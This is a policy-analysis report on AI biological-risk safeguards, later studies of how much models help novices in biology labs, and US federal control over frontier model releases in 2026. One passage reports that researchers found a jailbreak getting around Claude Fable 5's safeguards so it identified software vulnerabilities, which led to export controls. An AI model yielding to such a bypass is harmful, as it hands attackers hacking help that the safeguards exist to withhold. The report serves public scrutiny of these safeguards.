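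The biological safeguards have lasted longer, probably in part because they are affordable. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 Standard at "reasonable costs" and warns that this may not be true of higher levels. The record so far is therefore little evidence of whether either company would keep an expensive biological safeguard while a competitor sold a similar model without one. Anthropic now says in its policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

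## What later studies found about help to novices

Both companies kept their biological safeguards into late 2026, but neither had shown in 2025 that its models needed them. Outside researchers have since tried to measure how much models help novices, and the developers have tested many newer models.

### What the 2025 tests could show

Three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique of the tests behind decisions like Anthropic's. Ho and Berg compared the biological testing of eight developers and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also considered Anthropic "largely justified" in adding its safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because a test too weak to prove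 a danger may also be too weak to rule it out.

Many of the tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Two of the three most common ones had largely saturated by June 2025:

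- LAB-Bench, which covers general research skills, had saturated. In one part of it, models look for errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could simply look up the correct version.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, had also saturated. Many of its questions struck Ho and Berg as closer to a science quiz than to real work.
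- The Virology Capabilities Test had not. The best score was o3's 43.8%, about twice the expert average but far from full marks. Ho and Berg found this test much more informative than the other two because it deals with practical problems that virologists learn to solve through experience.

Anthropic had called the virology test saturated because its models beat the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. They argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous.

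Later studies also suggested a better reading of the "raw uplift" of 0.8, an unclear figure that Anthropic gave as an alternative upper limit in its planning trial. If raw uplift means the gain divided by the score with the model, 0.8 is equivalent to the 5× limit, because four-fifths of a score that has risen fivefold is gain. Anthropic probably meant this, though the limit would still have been out of reach.

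The tests did not answer sceptics' two larger objections, which were that making a weapon takes physical skill acquired through practice, and that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics might be overstating the first point, and that some people already have access to suitable laboratories. They expected that only trials in a real laboratory could address these doubts, but warned that such trials might exaggerate the danger if they supplied the equipment, or understate it if they ended too soon.

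### A trial in a real laboratory

One such trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), began two weeks later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

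The trial bears directly on the declarations because participants had access to two of the three systems concerned. They had Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks, both without safety classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the study and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

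The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one of the kind used in gene therapy. Participants had a working laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

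The main outcome measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

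Models therefore made no significant difference to the main outcome. They may have helped with growing cells, where the group with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner. But the difference in success rates on that task is significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and it is one of several comparisons, so the evidence is fairly weak. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

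Hong and colleagues found clearer signs of help when they looked at partial progress. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%.

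The models were least useful when novices had to rely on them for technical details. On the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but the requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

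### Why the result settles less than it seems to

The main comparison rests on only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. The 95% interval for the main outcome is compatible with effects ranging from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

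The declarations are consistent with this result. Both companies had said only that they could not rule out significant help from their models, and the trial could not rule it out either. Comparing the upper estimate of 2.62 with the 2.8× limit in Anthropic's planning trial cannot show that the models were safe, because the estimate is for success in laboratory work and the limit is for scores on a written plan. Anthropic did not publish an equivalent limit for laboratory work.

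The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for advice, and they had eight weeks, whereas the novice described in Anthropic's policy has funding and up to a year.

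The trial is stronger evidence against dramatic claims. If the best models of mid-2025 had turned beginners into competent virologists, many more than four of 77 would have completed the core tasks, and a success rate near the planned 40% would have been easy to detect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not very worried by a figure like 1.42×, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He would worry about a tenfold speedup, and most about models that let people do things they otherwise could not. The trial gives little evidence that models did this for the core tasks.

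However, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill that experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This result challenges the sceptics, because practical skill may be a weaker barrier than many people assume, at least for the easier steps. Anthropic's small pilot of 2024 had also suggested this.

### Why studies on computers found larger gains

Researchers who tested novices on written or computer-based work found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices long sessions with several models on a range of biosecurity-related tasks. These novices outperformed others who had only the internet and beat experts on some tasks. The main result was a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. According to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, this was a rise from about 5% to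 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

A multiplier depends heavily on how well novices do without help. Anthropic's planning trial produced a smaller multiplier, 2.53×, from a much larger gain of 38 percentage points. When novices can do almost nothing unaided, even a modest improvement will tend to produce a large multiplier.

UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This task is closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, but it is still a written test. The result supports Anthropic's finding that models help with planning. Among the written studies, only OpenAI's novice quizzes on ChatGPT agent showed no clear benefit, but their participants used the product with its safeguards on.

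The studies probably disagree mostly because they set different kinds of task. In a written task, the model can do much of the work, and the novice only has to copy a good answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. A good plan is still valuable to an attacker, so the written studies measure part of the danger, but they leave out the laboratory work, where most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed.

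Results also depend on participants' experience. Someone with no background cannot easily tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and may not know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using models, yet 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for help. More experienced users might have got much more from the same systems. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. The specialists OpenAI consulted on ChatGPT agent had a similar view.

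Finally, the results apply to the models available at the time. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, because models, the tools built around them and people's skill at using them would all improve. By late 2026 the systems in their trial were more than a year old, so the trial is useful for judging the decisions of 2025 but much less useful for judging newer models.

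### Anthropic's models after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic adopted a simpler rule instead of trying to settle the question that Claude Opus 4 had raised. Any model with general ability similar to or greater than Claude Opus 4's gets the ASL-3 safeguards. By February 2026 the rule covered Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Sonnet models, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2.

In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic said it had not repeated the planning trial for Opus 4.6. It now reserved such expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide which safeguards the model needed. This left the company with no direct measurement of how much its best model at the time helped people. Anthropic acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and more advanced models. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about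 the importance of practical skill, and it could test models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

The automated tests could not fill the gap, as scores from three of the company's leading models show.

| Test | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.83 | Below 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

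Anthropic may not have scored every model in the same way, so small differences mean little. But on the first task, a model from September 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4 had 16 months earlier, although it was far more capable in general. Anthropic also planned to retire a test about evading the checks on DNA orders, because it doubted that a good score meant the designs would work.

Since the policy rewrite of early 2026, Anthropic has called its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. CB-1 still concerns novices and known weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. It took the same approach to Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. Outsiders sometimes say such models have met the threshold, which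 is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

### The higher threshold

Anthropic's harder decisions in 2026 were about the CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts and has little to do with novices. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, but the evidence was mixed.

Outside specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved experts time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody had yet given any model a 4. These scores are a rough guide at best, because there were few raters and they disagreed widely.

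In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This result is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, since CB-2 is about whether a model can replace a specialist, but five teams are too few to establish much.

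Anthropic relied mainly on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas, went along with a user's poor framing of a problem, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and confidently gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors more often, while others tended to carry them forward. That would limit a novice even more than an expert, and it fits what happened on the DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial. Anthropic was slightly less confident because it suspected that these weaknesses were worse in the helpful-only version its testers used than in the finished model.

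MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this judgment depends heavily on exercises with human participants. Another critique, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, objects to using a single final threshold, because any missing ability then counts as a reason to say that the model has not crossed it. If developers committed in advance to intermediate levels, partial evidence would trigger stronger measures, and a developer would have to justify not acting. This seems right, though someone would still have to decide where to set those levels.

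Anthropic has partly done this. It gave Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, without declaring that any of the three had reached CB-2. If Anthropic misjudged whether a model had reached the threshold, the public version would therefore still have more than the old protections.

### Would the tests notice a sudden jump?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, but organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

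In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. By his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen moderately and then makes an overall judgment. He wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, causing a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

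The results he quotes show why this worry is reasonable. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, which implies a seven- or eightfold speed-up. That is not far below the tenfold speed-up that Mowshowitz said in August would worry him, although this was a benign exercise and the estimate is rough. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If low feasibility keeps the model below the threshold, a new technique or better tools could raise feasibility quickly, perhaps after release, and earlier tests would miss the change.

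Anthropic could partly answer this by repeating its tests on released models as people find better ways to use them. It could also publish the feasibility score at which it would act. Without that score, outsiders can see that a model has improved but not how close Anthropic thinks the model is to requiring action.

### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI also kept applying its lower classification as its models improved, including to GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. In biology, its higher level, Critical, covers substantially helping experts create new threats. OpenAI first applied the Critical label in September, to Astra, because of cybersecurity.

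SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows biological scores rising across model generations, even when refusals count against the models. Some newer models appear weaker than older ones in the same family only because their developers trained or configured them to refuse risky questions.

These gains match what OpenAI expected when it labelled GPT-5 as High capability in biology, but they do not show that GPT-5 itself could meaningfully help a novice.

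### Classifications that neither company resolved

Neither company appears to have confirmed or withdrawn its 2025 classification. Anthropic did not report any finding that would return Claude Opus 4 to the second level, or announce that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. OpenAI moved on to newer models without publishing a final conclusion about ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

Once the safeguards exist, a developer has little reason to settle the matter. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 system card that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. The 2025 precaution was still reasonable, because the companies could not rule out serious harm and later studies have not ruled it out either. But the precaution can become permanent by default if nobody revisits it, and biologists whose harmless questions the classifiers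 block have an interest in knowing whether the original concern was correct.

Anthropic slightly raised its estimate of its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 to low but not negligible in August. In the August report, it also disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to Mowshowitz, the classifiers were off for almost a year for about 50,000 people because their traffic carried a label meant for internal use. Anthropic was mainly worried that it might have made other mistakes of the same kind.

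Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases involved models below the Fable and Mythos class. According to WDBO, the report includes attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts are evidence that safeguards are needed, but they do not show whether anyone would have succeeded using a model without them.

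## US federal control over model releases in 2026

The Trump administration spent much of 2025 resisting new rules for AI developers. But in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on the market and asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of another. Officials acted mainly because new models had become very good at hacking, and biological risk had little to do with the change.

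In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. It shared the model with 50 organisations so they could find and repair software flaws. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve these users and the government. The White House's cybersecurity office then discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports.

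On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, similar to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity (*US and tech firms strike deal to review AI models*, 2026). Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. xAI had launched Grok 4 in 2025 without publishing any biological tests.

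### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A May draft would have let the government examine models for up to 90 days. Some officials had earlier compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The final order cut the examination period to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

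The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three parts:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
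3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention biology. If a model could help a novice obtain a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, it would not qualify as a covered model.

The 30-day period also makes more sense for cybersecurity than for biology. A bank or water company that gets a model a month before attackers do can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. Vaccines and treatments for a new disease usually take much longer than a month to develop. A biological review would therefore need to concentrate on whether the safeguards work, or whether the developer should release the model at all.

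Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that statement applies only to the section, and elsewhere in the order he preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary process could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

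CAISI has only a minor role in the order, through its parent body, NIST. Administration officials also told it to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This reduced the public's chance of seeing CAISI's biological findings, almost none of which had been public before.

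### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. He relied on export control laws, which let the government restrict civilian technology with intelligence uses. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

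The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known case of its kind.

The immediate cause was a cybersecurity jailbreak. Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that, according to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to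 the flaw and said it had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Both sides' accounts of the dispute concerned cybersecurity.

Some observers suspected another motive. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company tried to limit military uses of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export controls were meant to hurt Anthropic. There is not enough public evidence to confirm or dismiss this, but the way Commerce made the decision makes the suspicion harder to dispel. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Such a review could have tested the technical case for the controls and made it harder for the dispute to influence the outcome.

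The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations on 26 June. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and both models returned the next day.

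In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The government therefore gained some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built, without any new law.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

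OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while both Anthropic models were still unavailable to the public. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

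RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", but considered it the best way to reach a wider release. When OpenAI publicly explained the delay, it mentioned the government's request but no particular danger. Cybersecurity is the most likely reason for the request, since the June order and the action against Anthropic both concerned it. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology, but there is no sign that this led to the request.

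### A framework that only the participants can read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House did not say what the framework contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

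Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers complained about being left out. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the rules secret gives large companies an advantage. A company that knows the rules can plan its testing and launch dates around them, while a smaller rival may not learn that its model is covered until the model is almost ready for release. Groups from both left and right have asked the White House to publish the rules.

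Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a "trusted partner". The question became urgent in September, when the White House asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to find out what was in the framework, which companies were taking part and what legal authority it rested on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

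In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office listed 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark implying that the framework was unclassified, though the office may consider only some passages classified.

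The framework's treatment of biological risk is therefore mostly unknown. The order requires only a cyber benchmark, so a model probably enters the process because of its hacking ability. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concludes from press leaks that the framework leaves out many core safety concerns. The most capable models tend to be good at both hacking and biology, so the government may still see many of the models with strong biological capabilities. CAISI can also test for biological risk under its separate agreements. But there is no public evidence that a bad result on a biological test would delay a release, or that officials have agreed what would count as a bad result.

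### Rebuilding biodefence

The administration had cut much of its biosecurity staff in 2025. By August 2026 it was trying to regain some of that expertise, having reopened the White House pandemic office in the spring. The Jerusalem Post relays two further developments:

- The White House was starting an initiative that involved its cybersecurity office and a top official from the Department of Health and Human Services.
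- The former health official who led the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines in Trump's first term had moved to the Pentagon. He was looking for ways to use AI to prepare for pandemics and deter biological warfare.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that a former White House expert doubted the rebuilding would produce any policy with "staying power" after the loss of so many specialists. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) recommends restoring more capacity in the White House and updating the national biodefence strategies. More staff would also help the government judge what developers tell it.

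On 6 October, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, the government's most direct agreement with developers about biology. It calls on companies to strengthen their internal controls on risks including biosecurity, with internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and companies largely decide for themselves which safeguards to use and when a risk is serious enough to act on, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did under their own safety frameworks.

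The November policy on DNA orders is firmer, but it places no requirements on AI developers. So in 2026 the federal government used compulsion against an AI model because of hacking, but relied mostly on persuasion to address biological risk.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner calls the new arrangements a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare. Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and argues this more fully in his article for that organisation.

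Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step did. His reason is that the administration now influences which standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. The action against Anthropic also makes the voluntary part difficult to refuse. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and Conner thinks the company must have taken into account that a competitor had just lost its two best products.

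Conner's main worry is that secret rules could enable abuse. In his hypothetical examples, a president blocks one company's model but allows a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested, or the administration gives one political party's national committee early access before an election. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

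Some commentators on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats that month's events as proof. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a related criticism by legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for when to use it.

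Opponents of the licensing label point first to the order itself, which states that it does not create a licensing system. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a supporting statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* places the June order well short of licensing, but accepts that the action against Anthropic went further.

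The timing also weakens part of Conner's argument. The voluntary framework did not exist on 12 June, so Anthropic cannot have been in trouble for refusing to join it. The export controls were a response to a specific flaw and lasted 18 days.

Comparing the arrangements with an ordinary licensing system shows where the label fits:

| Usual feature of licensing | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law gives an agency power over the product | Commerce used general export control law, and Congress passed no law on model releases |
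| Applicants can read the criteria | The cyber threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished |
| A company needs approval before release | Not formally, but OpenAI got a "green light" before its broad launch |
| Ignoring the agency brings a penalty | None under the June order, but Lutnick threatened penalties under export control law |
| A company can challenge a refusal | The June order creates no right that a company can enforce in court |

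The arrangements are probably better described as an "informal veto" than as "licensing", because they lack the features that make licensing predictable. "Licensing" is still a fair description of the pressure on a company with a new model that is very good at hacking, since ignoring a request to wait would be a large commercial risk. War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable interruptions may push customers towards Chinese models. Companies would also find a strict written rule easier to satisfy.

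Nobody has tested this veto on a biological risk. The Commerce Department could perhaps use export controls again if a model gave dangerous help with biology, but a company cannot know in advance what evidence would lead the department to do so.

### Deciding in advance what should trigger action

Raj Panjabi, the White House's top biosecurity official under President Biden, wants the government to settle that question before an emergency. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when he learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because the team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the sign of a real emergency. They checked data from nearby hospitals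 and found no unusual rise in cases.

He proposes three similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

| Evidence to watch for | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before deployment |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
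| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of desktop DNA synthesizers |

Panjabi believes people still face a substantial barrier in going from written knowledge to laboratory work, and he is more concerned with whether AI helps them overcome it than with whether a model answers a dangerous question. He deliberately leaves such answers out of his triggers, which would avoid some false alarms from knowledge tests.

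The main difficulty is that the government would have to take several of the actions before the triggers occur. Independent testing is one of the best ways to discover that a novice has overcome an expert-level problem, and officials can hardly trace an AI-designed sequence that nobody has marked. If the government waited for a trigger before taking these steps, it might never see the evidence that one had occurred. The actions make more sense as permanent measures, with a stronger response, such as restricting a model, reserved for when a trigger occurs.

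The third trigger would also be hard to recognise. A laboratory trial with 153 novices could not establish whether models helped them complete its core tasks, so officials could easily disagree about whether AI had "substantially" reduced the need for experience. Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether its own thresholds had been met.

A RAND report from August recommends nine measures that would work together, including controls on access to risky biological data and better detection of misuse. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Restricting data could slow medical research, which depends heavily on open sharing. Guerra proposes tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive datasets. Someone would have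 to decide who is legitimate, and researchers at small or foreign institutions could find it harder to prove their legitimacy than those at large American universities.

### Private auditors and wider defences

Harvard's Belfer Center published a broader plan the same month, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). It covers the risks of general-purpose AI models alongside biological data, specialised design tools and DNA screening, as well as legal liability for the biological risks of models. But most of the report is about detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and recovering from it, defences that would be used only after the harm had begun.

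Licensed private auditors could provide the independent testing that Panjabi wants. A public body would approve the auditors and set their standards, and the auditors would examine developers' models and safeguards. The government would not need to hire every specialist itself, and companies would no longer be the only judges of their own tests.

There are three serious objections to this:

- **Independence.** If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that is strict may lose business. The public body could assign auditors instead, or pay them from a levy on developers.
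- **Expertise and security.** Few people understand both frontier models and biological weapons. A proper audit would also require access to helpful-only models, so each new auditor would be another place from which a dangerous model could leak.
- **Standards.** Without an agreed limit on uplift, an auditor would probably end up checking only whether the company had followed its own procedure.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. Licensing the auditors would make them more credible, but it would not supply the missing standard.

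### Bills in Congress

Congress had several proposals for binding rules in 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address federal power over models. Senate negotiators were also working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. A bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening had not advanced between January and October, when Panjabi's article appeared.

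Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its reasons, companies could challenge the decision in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Anthropic's response to the June order against its models, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), similarly supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law.

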